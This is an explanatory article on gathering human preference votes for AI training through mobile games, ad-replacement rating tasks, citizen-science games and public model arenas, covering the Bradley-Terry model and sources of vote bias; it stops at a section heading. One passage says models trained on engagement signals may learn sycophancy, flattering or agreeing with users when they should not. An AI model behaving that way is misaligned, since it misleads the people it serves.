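# Collecting preference data for AI through games and consumer apps

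## What preference data is and what a game changes

Preference data records which of two or more outputs a person preferred. The outputs may be chatbot answers, generated images or working websites. Developers use the data to train AI models or to rank them. The data usually comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt (the instruction typed into the model) and picks one. This pick is commonly called a vote.

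Developers collect votes because some qualities are hard to define in writing. Nobody has a formula for a kind tone or a good short poem, but most readers can say which of two poems they prefer. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Professional annotators supply most of the preference data for the best-known chatbots, and they are expensive. In the lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and adds that buyers throw out much of the first batches. Games can be far cheaper, which explains the interest in them. For *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) let players of Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game, earn in-game rewards by comparing images instead of watching ads. In three weeks,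 the game collected slightly under 10,000 usable votes and lost about $8 in advertising revenue. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the contract pays for annotators who follow long written instructions, and the $8 excludes the work of building the system and any fall in the value of the game's currency.

Besides paid annotation, votes can come from games with a purpose, citizen science and consumer apps. In a game with a purpose, playing produces data that someone needs. In citizen science, unpaid volunteers collect or classify research data. The consumer apps are products that people use for their own ends and that ask for a vote along the way, as when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side or an image generator offers several pictures to choose from.

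*From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2011) proposed what is now the standard definition of *gamification* as the use of game design elements in non-game contexts. Gamified collection of preference data is slightly broader. It includes points, ranks and the pleasure of play, and also free access to something people want, such as a strong AI model, in return for votes. It excludes paying annotators for each judgement, even if their screen shows a progress bar. It also excludes votes by one AI model on another's answers, and the older practice of training an AI system to play a game.

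### From a vote to a score

One vote records that one person once picked A over B. To turn many votes into something a computer can train on, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a single score. If A has the score a and B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it.

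Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B. Setting the left side to 0.75 gives exp(−(a − b)) = 1/0.75 − 1 = 1/3, so a − b = ln 3, or about 1.10. For any single pair, the gap a − b is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Only this gap affects the predictions, so scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same votes as scores of 101.10 and 100.

Gaps also add up. If B wins 75 of 100 votes against a third output, C, then A leads C by 2.20, and the formula predicts that A would win 90 of 100 votes against C, even though nobody has compared the two. This lets a site rank a long list of models when each visitor sees only two of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the strong assumptions behind this prediction. Preferences must be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture everything that matters about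 an output, only the difference between two numbers may affect the vote, and the result must not depend on who is voting. Real voters often break these assumptions. For example, C might be the funniest of the three outputs but the least accurate, so its result against A would depend on how many voters care more about humor than accuracy.

A score gap calculated from votes doesn't help with an answer that nobody has voted on. A reward model can score such an answer because it is trained on preference data to predict which output people would prefer. Lambert explains that developers usually build it from a language model with a small extra layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. In training, the reward model scores both answers in each recorded pair, and the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives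 to the actual vote. If A is ahead by 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 if the vote was for A and 1.39 if it was for B. Over the 100 votes in the example, the total penalty is lowest when the gap is exactly ln 3, so a model trained on only that pair settles on the same gap as the hand calculation. With many thousands of different pairs, it has to find features of the text that explain the votes in general.

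The developer then has the main model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model towards higher scores, with a second penalty for drifting too far from its original version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating the reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A sound evaluation checks whether the reward model predicts votes held back from training, whether its probabilities match the actual frequencies, and how the finished model behaves.

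Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the votes without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before DPO began. It calculates the penalty with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Labels and preferences

A preference is a person's answer to a question that has no right answer, such as "Which of these two pictures do you like better?" It differs from a label, which answers a question that does have one, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) similarly separates labelling, such as naming the species of a plant, from evaluation, which includes picking the better of two AI answers.

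Preference data can include votes on answers to factual questions, where one answer may be true and the other false. Each vote still records only which answer the person chose. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one may simply be less wrong or clearer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a false answer.

Older labelling games checked players' answers in ways that depended on there being a right answer. Designers mixed in pictures whose contents they already knew, and distrusted players who got those wrong. They also rewarded agreement, as in the ESP Game, where two strangers scored by typing the same word for the same picture. And they asked several players about each picture and kept the most common answer. If each of five players recognises a dog 90% of the time, and they err independently, the majority is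 right more than 99% of the time.

The same check fails when applied to preferences. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a majority vote among five randomly chosen people will pick A about 68% of the time, and a vote among a thousand will pick it almost always. Adding voters makes the result more certain but doesn't correct any error, because the people who prefer B aren't mistaken. If the designer stores only the winner, the data leaves out their preference. Rewarding agreement does further harm because it gives players who prefer B a reason to vote for A. Harvey and colleagues argue that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy even for labels, since annotators can share a misreading of the instructions, and that for preferences it is not necessarily meaningful at all.

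Disagreement between annotators is also hard to interpret. When two people disagree about which of two options is better, they may have different tastes, one may have been unsure, or one may not have bothered to read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes these causes as difficult to tell apart, and approaches the problem by recording how annotators moved through the text as they read. Few game developers could ask their players to be recorded this way.

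The usual ways of processing preference data mostly hide this problem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of paid judgements, had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers, then averaged the three judgements that lay closest together to limit the effect of outliers. This is a sensible defence against carelessness, but it also discards the judgements of people with unusual taste. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the work of two unnamed models, in this case websites built to the user's own request. The researchers removed ties, kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites, and treated each remaining vote as "ground truth", meaning a known correct answer. That is fair when the goal is to predict what that user chose, but it overstates what a vote shows about which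 website was better.

A test of attention is all that remains of the old checks. Zhou made some pairs unambiguous by taking one of the two images from an entirely different prompt, so a player who read the prompt could hardly miss the right one. Around 6,000 of the more than 16,000 answers in the game went to such pairs, so over a third of the answers produced no preference data. The average player got 74% of these pairs right. The game removed poor performers quickly, so the typical vote came from a player with 83% accuracy. These figures measure only whether players paid attention. Someone who passes every test pair can still choose the brighter picture in all the others, and test pairs of this kind will not reveal it.

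### What can come between a preference and a vote

A person's "real" preference is hard to define. Lambert observes that preferences drift with experience and can shift during a long run of comparisons, and some behavioural economists doubt that stable preferences exist. For judging a collection method, it is enough to define a preference as the choice a person would make after looking properly at both outputs, with nothing to gain from either answer. The recorded vote can differ from that choice because of the question, the incentive, the mix of players, or the app's interest in keeping its users.

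More votes do not fix any of these problems. With 100 independent votes split 75 to 25, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 1.10 runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 10,000 votes split the same way, it narrows to between 1.05 and 1.14. A popular game can reach that precision cheaply and still be wrong, because the formula uses only wins and losses and counts a hurried tap the same as a considered choice.

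What a vote means depends first on the question players were asked. Zhou told players to select the image that best matched the prompt, so they were supposed to choose that image even if they found the other more beautiful. Anyone who uses those votes to train a model to make beautiful pictures has misread them. Layout also influences votes. As Lambert writes, "Every interface shapes the preference it captures."

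Incentives change how much care a player takes, and sometimes which answer earns a reward. If 20 of the 100 voters in the earlier example want only the coins and tap at random, their votes split evenly. The other 80 split 60 to 20, so A wins 70 to 30 and the gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. This is the milder case, because random taps only weaken the measured preference. If the same 20 people always tap the left-hand picture, and A is always on the left, A wins 80 to 20 and the gap grows to 1.39. Players may also rush. Zhou suspected that many players did not read the prompt in detail, and proposed a timer to slow them down.

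A vote total can mislead even when every vote is honest and careful, if an unrepresentative group casts most of the votes. Suppose half of the voters are devoted players who choose A 90% of the time, and the other half are casual visitors who choose it 60% of the time. If everyone votes equally often, A gets the same 75% as before. If the devoted players cast four out of every five votes, A's share rises to 84% and the gap to 1.66, though nobody has changed their mind. Participation in games can easily be that uneven. For example, 16 of Zhou's 188 players did nearly half of the labelling. Whether this skewed the result depends on whether those 16 had unusual taste, which can't be determined from vote counts alone.

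A company's interest in keeping its users is the hardest of the four to see in the data. Unlike a researcher who runs a game to collect votes, a company that runs a chat app also wants people to come back, and it can record a longer conversation or a return visit as a sign of preference without asking the user. Lambert lists page-view time and the closing of a tab among such stand-ins, and criticises using them without studying how they interact with later training. A model trained on them may learn whatever holds attention, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. The company's choices also affect whose preferences it can measure. Someone who dislikes the first ten answers may delete the app, so the next version of the model learns from the people who stayed.

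## Choosing where players make the comparison

Where people vote determines who picks the pairs, how long a voter spends on each pair, and whether several people judge the same one. Outside paid annotation, collectors mostly choose between a task inside an existing game or app, a volunteer science project, and an arena.

| Format | What people do | What the collector gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
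| Task inside a game or app | Compare a ready-made pair in a few seconds, often in place of an advert | Quick votes on pairs the collector chose, with many votes on one pair if needed | Lost advertising, or a fee per vote |
| Volunteer science project | Solve or classify a small piece of a research problem | Many overlapping answers to each piece | Long design work before launch, then little per answer |
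| Public arena | Type a request of their own and compare two models' answers | Votes on real requests, usually one vote per pair | Two new model answers for nearly every vote |

### GameLabel-10K: votes in place of adverts

Armchair Commander, the mobile strategy game behind GameLabel-10K, lets players watch adverts in return for in-game rewards. Such offers attract few players and earn developers little, so in 2024 Zhou arranged with the game's developer to replace some of the adverts with a labelling task. For the task, Zhou took a collection of 100,000 prompts for image generators, removed every prompt containing a word from a list of inappropriate terms, and used the image model Flux-Schnell to generate two pictures for each of the remaining 30,000.

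Players first saw a slideshow with the instructions and a notice that the study would use their answers. Those who agreed judged five pairs in a sitting, one pair at a time. Every new player started on the unambiguous test pairs. The software gradually replaced these with ordinary pairs for players who did well. It permanently removed players who did badly from the task, and they went back to watching adverts. Players earned more currency for higher accuracy, which the software measured only on the test pairs so that players would not earn less for having unusual taste.

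In three weeks, 188 players gave over 16,000 answers, about 6,000 of them on test pairs. Zhou used the game's average revenue per advert to estimate that it lost $8 in advertising, or about 8 cents per hundred usable votes. Zhou also looked for indirect losses, such as a fall in the value of the game's currency, but the game's revenue varied too much from month to month to show any.

Accuracy on the test pairs was 74% averaged over players but 83% averaged over labels, because poor performers left early. For example, if one player leaves after giving 10 labels with 50% accuracy and another gives 90 labels with 90% accuracy, the average is 70% over players but 86% over labels. The average over labels is the relevant figure for training on the data.

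Even players who score 83% may be guessing often. Random tapping would score 50%, so players who judged two thirds of the pairs correctly and tapped at random on the rest would score 83%. If they treated ordinary pairs the same way, a true preference of 75 to 25 would appear in the votes as 67 to 33, and the gap in Bradley-Terry scores would shrink from 1.10 to 0.69. But some errors probably came from careful players who didn't know which picture fit the prompt. Zhou noticed that players struggled with prompts that named obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar art styles.

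Players gave 87 answers on average, but 16 of them gave nearly half of all the answers, and one of those 16 gave over 2,000, about an eighth of the total. Zhou suggests that people who play historical war games may know more history than other gamers and so label some prompts more accurately. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, these players may also like different pictures than other people do, which would be a drawback for anyone collecting preferences.

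Zhou dropped the tie option after a brief trial in which some players chose "tie" by default, even when one image was clearly better. Without a tie button, a player who likes both pictures equally still has to pick one, and that vote can't be told apart from a real preference. To compensate, Zhou let several players judge the same pair, so that an even split could show that neither picture was much better. But only about 1,100 of the roughly 6,800 pairs received more than one vote. Zhou also tried showing four pictures at once to get more information per screen, but players on phones couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

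The test pairs check whether players can match a picture to its prompt, not their taste. Even on the ordinary pairs, players may not all have been answering the same question. They were told to match the prompt, but Zhou elsewhere describes the task as picking the higher-quality image. These criteria favor different images when the better-looking one leaves out something the prompt asked for.

Zhou first published the dataset without any training result. The revised version of 23 October 2024 added one from fine-tuning Flux-Schnell, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Zhou used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data included only the pictures that players had preferred, so the model learned to imitate those pictures without the information that a comparison adds, which is what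 each one was preferred to.

Zhou reports that the fine-tuned model followed prompts better, but supports this with only a few side-by-side pictures and gives no score or count of how often the new model did better. The new model's pictures were also worse in other respects. To test whether bad labels caused this, Zhou fine-tuned the same model on its own pictures and saw a similar loss of quality, which suggests that the cause was training on generated images. Zhou doesn't report whether the model from this control run also followed prompts better. If it did, the players' choices might have contributed nothing. The experiment shows that ordinary players will label images for game currency at very low cost, but it is weak evidence that the labels improve a model.

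### The same swap across thousands of apps

Before *GameLabel-10K*, *TruEyes* (2022) put image-labelling tasks where adverts would go in a copy of Orble, an ad-funded mobile game in which the player steers a ball between orbits. The study recruited and paid its 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A test with paid recruits can show that such software works, but not how many ordinary players would choose a labelling task over an advert.

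The start-up Rapidata now sells this kind of labelling to AI companies. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users of apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush can choose between watching an advert and spending a few seconds on a rating task. Rapidata's chief executive, Jason Corkill, told VentureBeat that 50% to 60% of users choose the task. Rapidata charges from $4 per 1,000 responses, about five times what Zhou's votes cost in lost advertising, but a commercial price also has to cover the software, the screening and the app owners' share. Rapidata gives its reach as over 32 million people in one place on its website and over 10 million in another, so the size of the crowd is uncertain.

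The format can produce many votes quickly. In *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), Rapidata compared four image models using over 2 million votes, collected within a few days from 144,292 people in 145 countries. That is about 15 votes per person, compared with 87 answers per player in Zhou's game. Each session had up to three comparisons, and preference sessions took 12.5 seconds on average. Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum time had to wait five seconds before continuing, a delay similar to the timer Zhou proposed.

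Rapidata also avoided the ambiguity in Zhou's task by asking separate questions. Some voters chose the image they preferred, others the more plausible one, with fewer impossible-looking things, and others the one that better matched a caption. Only the last group saw the prompt. The ranking changed with the question. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model at the time, came second of four on preference and on matching the caption, but last on plausibility.

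Buyers of such votes may learn little about who cast them. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), which tested whether AI models can stand in for human voters, used Rapidata votes that had no voter identifier and came with at most a country, a language and a reliability score. About half of the full collection had no information about the voter at all. VentureBeat reports that Rapidata tracks users through anonymised IDs, so the company may keep the IDs but leave them out of the data it passes on. If so, a buyer can't check, as Zhou could, whether a few people cast most of the votes.

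### Volunteer science: dividing a task and combining the answers

Citizen science projects have long split large jobs among strangers and combined the results. Galaxy Zoo, for example, asks volunteers to classify galaxies by shape from photographs. *10 simple rules to create a serious game* (2017) credits it with 48 publications by 2014. Each photograph is a separate task that many volunteers complete, and the astronomers record what share of them gave each answer, such as "spiral" or "elliptical". Researchers who need a clean sample can use only the galaxies on which nearly everybody agreed, while others can work with the shares themselves. *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* (2013) reports that some image-labelling systems likewise pool more than 20 players' answers for a single image.

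Recording the share of votes for each answer also works well for preferences, because it keeps the minority's view. But the share means something different. When 60% of volunteers call a galaxy a spiral, the galaxy still has one true shape, and the photograph is probably blurred or faint. A split over which of two pictures is better may only reflect differences in taste. Pooling votes also doesn't remove a bias that most volunteers share, as Galaxy Zoo's team found when it showed volunteers mirrored images.

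Borderlands Science gives players a much harder problem. Biologists work out how microbes are related by lining up the same gene from many species, so that matching letters of the genetic code fall in the same column. Evolution inserts and deletes letters, so the sequences only line up with gaps in the right places. Software places these gaps imperfectly. Borderlands Science turns the task into a puzzle at an arcade booth inside Borderlands 3, a commercial shooting game, as Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*.

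Each puzzle comes from a small region of an alignment made by software. It shows 7 to 20 short sequences as stacks of coloured bricks, one colour per letter. The player inserts a limited number of gap bricks to push the others up, and scores points for each brick that matches a guide showing the most common letters in that row. To reach the next puzzle, the player must beat a target score set by a simple computer player. The guides and targets let the game score a solution immediately, although nobody knows the correct alignment.

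On average, 43 players solved each puzzle. The researchers measured how far each solution fell short of the puzzle's best score and how much it differed from the consensus of all the puzzle's players. They discarded the worst two thirds of solutions on these two measures combined. Each gap placement in the remaining solutions counted as a vote on where the original alignment had gone wrong. A standard alignment algorithm, adapted to use these votes, then produced the corrected version.

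To test whether the players had helped, the researchers used the new alignment to infer a family tree of the microbes and compared it with an established reference tree. The players' tree scored 48.4 on a combined measure of distance from the reference, where lower is better. The next best tree, from the same kind of simple algorithm that set the targets, scored 65.0, and trees from three standard alignment programs were even further from the reference. This is much stronger evidence that the players helped than agreement among them would have been, because they never saw the reference tree.

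Borderlands Science reached far more people than earlier science games. Over 4 million players solved more than 135 million puzzles in about three years, whereas Galaxy Zoo took ten years to pass a million participants. About 90% of the players who visited the booth finished the tutorial and at least one real puzzle. The equivalent figure was around 10% for Phylo, an earlier alignment game from the same laboratory. Physics World quotes Jérôme Waldispühl, the senior researcher, as saying that Borderlands Science collected five times more data in half a day than Phylo had in ten years.

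The Scientist's *Borderlands Gamers Fuel the Next Generation of Citizen Science* describes the Borderlands Science mini-game as the product of years of collaboration between game designers and scientists. Making the puzzle more fun also made each solution less useful. A few hundred Phylo puzzles can improve a small alignment, while Borderlands Science had to combine millions.

Fitting the task to the game, instead of adding points to a research form, should carry over to preferences, as should giving each item to many players. The consensus filter should not be carried over, because it would discard the minority's votes along with the careless ones. In Borderlands Science such a filter removes mostly mistakes, and comparing the results with the reference tree would have revealed the damage if it hadn't. Preference data has no reference tree, so the closest substitute is to train a model on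 the votes and ask people who never played whether they like its output better.

Preference games also lack the adjustable difficulty that kept people playing at the arcade booth. Delve's *When gamers become part of the AI supply chain* reports a study of Borderlands Science players by Setareh Farajollahzadeh and Rob Glew, who found that targets set too low drove away more players than targets set too high. A designer can make an alignment puzzle harder as the player improves, but people don't get better at knowing which picture they like, so a preference game has to keep its players some other way.

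When Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues removed all contributions from the most active 10% of players, their quality measures fell only 14% further than when they removed the same amount of data at random. They attribute this to the game's filtering by consensus and its rewarding players just for reaching the target, whereas Phylo depended on a small group of experts. A preference collector can run the same test by leaving out the heaviest voters and checking whether the ranking changes.

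### Arenas: voting on one's own request

In an arena, the voter supplies the question. On Arena, the largest such site, a visitor starts a session by typing a request, according to Arena's *How It Works*. In battle mode, the site shows answers from two unnamed models, and the visitor votes for the one that better fits their needs. The site then reveals the models' names, and the visitor can continue the conversation or start another. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws a new pair of models after each vote, even within the same chat.

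Arena's rankings count only votes cast before the models' names appear. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, or talk to a single model without voting. Arena collects these conversations for research but doesn't use them to rank models. Some of the unnamed models are unreleased versions that companies are testing under codenames. A version joins the public leaderboard only if the company releases it and it meets Arena's rules, so a company can test several versions and publish the score of only one.

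Arena's vote counts differ widely between its text leaderboard and its whole platform. The text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). For the whole platform, Arena published totals on 29 June 2026 of over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). Arena doesn't reconcile the two vote counts. Part of the difference must come from its separate leaderboards for images, video, web design and other tasks, and the platform total may also include votes on named models. The platform totals work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most use of the site produces no preference data.

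An arena needs a lot of votes because the best models are closely matched. In November 2026 the top two on the text leaderboard, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, were 7 points apart. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. With only direct votes between two such models, a collector would need nearly 10,000 of them to show with 95% confidence that the leader was ahead.

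The French government runs a smaller arena, compar:IA, to collect preferences in French, which are scarce in public datasets. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a session much like Arena's. After ticking a consent box, the user types a request or picks a suggested one, though suggestions account for less than 6% of requests. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and the user can keep talking to both. They can react to single messages, vote on the whole conversation, or both. The site then names the models and estimates how much energy each one used.

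By 7 February 2026, compar:IA offered 104 models and had drawn more than 300,000 visitors. It had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Users need no account and receive no pay, ranks or badges, whereas Yupp, another arena, rewarded votes with credits. Termignon and colleagues read the votes as spontaneous public engagement, partly because users have no such incentives. This is fair for people who find the site themselves, but less so for pupils who vote because a lesson calls for it. Schools and universities already use compar:IA widely. The team expects more than 1.5 million students, about five times the number of visitors by February, to use it in 2026 through PIX, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills.

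Voters in an arena write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted from the answer, while a player judging someone else's prompt has to guess. But people may behave differently in an arena than when they use a chatbot in private. Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors to compar:IA may send short, simple prompts designed to test the models. Visitors also avoid confidential or work-related requests because the site may publish what they type. As a result, compar:IA has little data on professional tasks, and its rankings may not apply to them.

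Most prompts are also new (about 70% each month, Arena said in June 2025), which makes it hard for companies to prepare their models for the test. The drawback is that usually only one person votes on a given pair of answers. If a visitor prefers the shorter answer, the data can't show whether nine out of ten people would have agreed or only half.

Generating the answers also costs money. Arena lists a median cost per task of 5 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon and 24 cents for Claude Fable 5.2. At those medians, a comparison between the two costs 29 cents, over 300 times the advertising revenue Zhou gave up for one vote, although cheaper models cost about a cent per task. Zhou's $8 leaves out the cost of generating the pictures, but a game can show one pair to any number of players, while an arena has to generate two new answers for nearly every vote. compar:IA began with free computing credits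 from companies including Google, Microsoft and the French host OVH, and now pays for model use itself with government funding.

### Matching the format to the need

A task inside an app suits pictures, short sounds and other outputs that people can judge in seconds. It is the best choice when many people must judge the same pair, for example to find out whether a picture divides opinion or is just mediocre. It works poorly for long text. Two answers of 300 words each take over two minutes to read, but Rapidata's preference sessions lasted 12.5 seconds. Rapidata says its service is not for long tasks that need specialists, such as medical or legal review. A small studio with its own players can repeat Zhou's experiment cheaply, but should treat it as a pilot because a few enthusiasts may supply most of the data.

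Arenas are better for comparing chatbots on the requests people actually make, and for long answers that a visitor has a reason to read. A developer who plans to train on the results should check the licence first. compar:IA publishes its data openly, but the answers from proprietary models and some others are available only for analysis and evaluation. A public body that wants preference data in a neglected language could reuse compar:IA's open-source software, as the French team is now doing with European partners, starting with Denmark.

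A full citizen science game is worth years of design work when the research question has a right answer and there is an independent way to check it. Few preference projects meet either condition. Volunteers may still be the best source of preference data when they care about the outcome. For example, speakers of a small language may want chatbots to use it well.

Collectors can also combine formats by showing app users a sample of short answers from an arena, with the original request above them. The arena provides realistic requests but only one vote on each pair of answers. An app has no requests of its own, but it can collect dozens of votes on the same pair. Comparing the two would show how often the arena vote matched what most app users prefer.

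## Laying out the question

After choosing a game, an app or an arena, a data collector has to decide what appears on the screen, such as which buttons to offer and which output to put on the left. These decisions can change the votes even when nobody's opinion changes. Most are easy to test by showing different layouts to randomly chosen players and comparing the results.

### A game about whom a car should spare

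The Moral Machine is a website about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. It opened in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a "serious game". Each screen pictured two outcomes of the same accident. The car either stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed a different group. Visitors could answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" only by choosing one of the two outcomes.

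A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: women against men, young against old, fit against unfit, high against low social status, humans against pets, and larger against smaller groups. The software also randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. At the end, visitors learned which characters they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everyone else's, and they could share the result on social media. The site went viral and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

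Each dilemma varied several things at once, so a single click doesn't show why the visitor made that choice. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which isolates the effect of one feature by averaging over many dilemmas in which the others vary. For age, they subtracted the share of cases in which visitors spared the older group from the share in which they spared the younger one. The difference was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. The preference for letting the car stay on course was much weaker, at 0.06, or 53% against 47%.

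The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The researchers grouped 130 countries by visitors' answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was strongest in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin America and countries with French influence. Visitors were self-selected and may not represent the population of their country.

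### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment, because every answer favoured one group over another. They recruited samples resembling the US and UK populations and analysed answers from 2,352 people who passed their attention checks. They asked how manufacturers should program the cars instead of showing accidents, and used a separate question for each feature. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to pick a group to save. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

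The participants who had to pick a group gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

Both figures can be accurate. People may want cars to ignore gender and still lean towards saving women if they have to choose. A forced choice records a slight lean as a full vote. In the Bradley-Terry model, 87.7% of the votes gives a gap of 1.96 between the two options' scores, which looks like a strong preference, although almost nobody wanted a car to act on it. The gap measures how consistently people choose one side, not how much they care.

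Awad and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, by deciding each dilemma on other grounds. The effect of age would indeed have disappeared if millions had done so, but that is a lot to expect of people clicking through pictures.

Their objection to the wording is stronger. Bigman and Gray's first two options contained the word "kill", while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. As the reply points out, support for equality was then 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. But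 the wording explains only part of the result, because support remained high on several questions, including gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%).

The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. On gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality, as in Bigman and Gray's study. On social status, visitors favoured executives in the game but chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this showed the value of letting people state a preference for equality directly.

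Age is the main remaining disagreement. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment of children and the elderly, while most slider users still favoured the young. The sliders may have encouraged this preference, because each started at an estimate based on the visitor's choices in the game. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among visitors who had moved the slider, but a slider moved only a little can still reflect its starting point.

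A preference game can copy Bigman and Gray's design by giving a random tenth of its players a third button marked "no real difference". If most of that group choose it for a pair that the other players split 88 to 12 on, players like the winner only slightly more. A developer may then want to give that pair less weight in training.

### Mirrored galaxies and swapped pairs

Voters can also favour one position on the screen, whatever appears there. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers showed a similar bias when they recorded whether a galaxy's spiral arms curved like an S or like its mirror image, a Z. The two should be about equally common in the sky, but S received 52% of nearly 4.8 million votes, an excess far too large to be chance.

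Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008, *Galaxy Zoo*) tested whether the excess of S votes came from the galaxies or the volunteers. They put three new images of each of 91,303 objects on the site, one in black and white and two mirrored. Mirroring turns every S into a Z, so a real excess of S galaxies would have produced an excess of Z votes, but S still received more. The unmirrored black-and-white images received on average 6.0% of their votes for S and 5.5% for Z, with the rest going to other categories such as elliptical galaxies. The mirrored images received 5.9% for S and 5.6% for Z.

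In a random sample, volunteers clearly classified 923 galaxies as S and 839 as Z. When Land and colleagues kept only the galaxies that were also clear when mirrored, they had 739 of each. They could not tell whether people recognise an S more easily or whether the design of the site had influenced the volunteers. But the bias was spread across users in general, so removing a few bad volunteers would not have helped. According to *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding bias in Galaxy Zoo 1* (2016), the excess of S galaxies seems to disappear if the site flips each image with a probability of one half, because the volunteers' bias then adds equally to both directions.

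A preference collector can do the same by putting each output on the left half of the time, at random, and recording its position with the vote. The Bradley-Terry model then needs one extra number, s, for the pull of the left side:

P(left output wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(left score − right score + s)))

Suppose output A beats output B in 80% of votes when A is on the left and 69% when A is on the right. The natural logarithms of the two win-to-loss ratios, 80/20 and 69/31, are 1.39 and 0.80. Their average, 1.09, is A's lead over B, and half their difference, 0.29, is the advantage of being on the left. If the two outputs were equally good, that advantage would give the left one 57% of the votes. If a collector randomised the sides but did not record them, A would win 74.5% of votes overall, which gives a lead of 1.07. Randomising alone therefore removes nearly all of the distortion in this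 example.

Showing some pairs to the same player twice, with the sides swapped, also helps to reveal careless voting. Suppose that in 1,000 such repeats, players choose the same output both times in 840, the left side both times in 100, and the right side both times in 60. If players had no side preference, the last two numbers would rarely differ by more than 25, so the difference of 40 is good evidence that they favor the left.

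The 160 inconsistent repeats also limit how much of the tapping could have been random. Someone who taps at random switches answers on about half of repeated pairs, so 160 inconsistencies would correspond to about 320 random repeats. The true number is probably lower, because careful players also switch between outputs they like equally. A game therefore shouldn't remove players for switching on close pairs. Switching on a pair with an obvious answer is much better evidence of carelessness.

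The second showing should come late enough that the player has forgotten the first, but not months later. Land and colleagues found that volunteers' behaviour changed from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a surge of visitors, so they compared only votes from the same period.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the model on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation before it started counting the votes in May. However, each term assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair. If people favour the left mainly when the answers are too long to read, a single correction will be too large for pairs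 of short answers and too small for pairs of long ones.

The order of the pairs can matter too, since a mediocre picture may look better after a run of bad ones. In the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues varied the order of the dilemmas and showed a short animation between them to clear the visitor's mind. They also ran the analysis using only each visitor's first complete session. This is a sensible check for any game that shows players how they compare with others, because seeing the comparison may change their later answers.

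### Length and formatting

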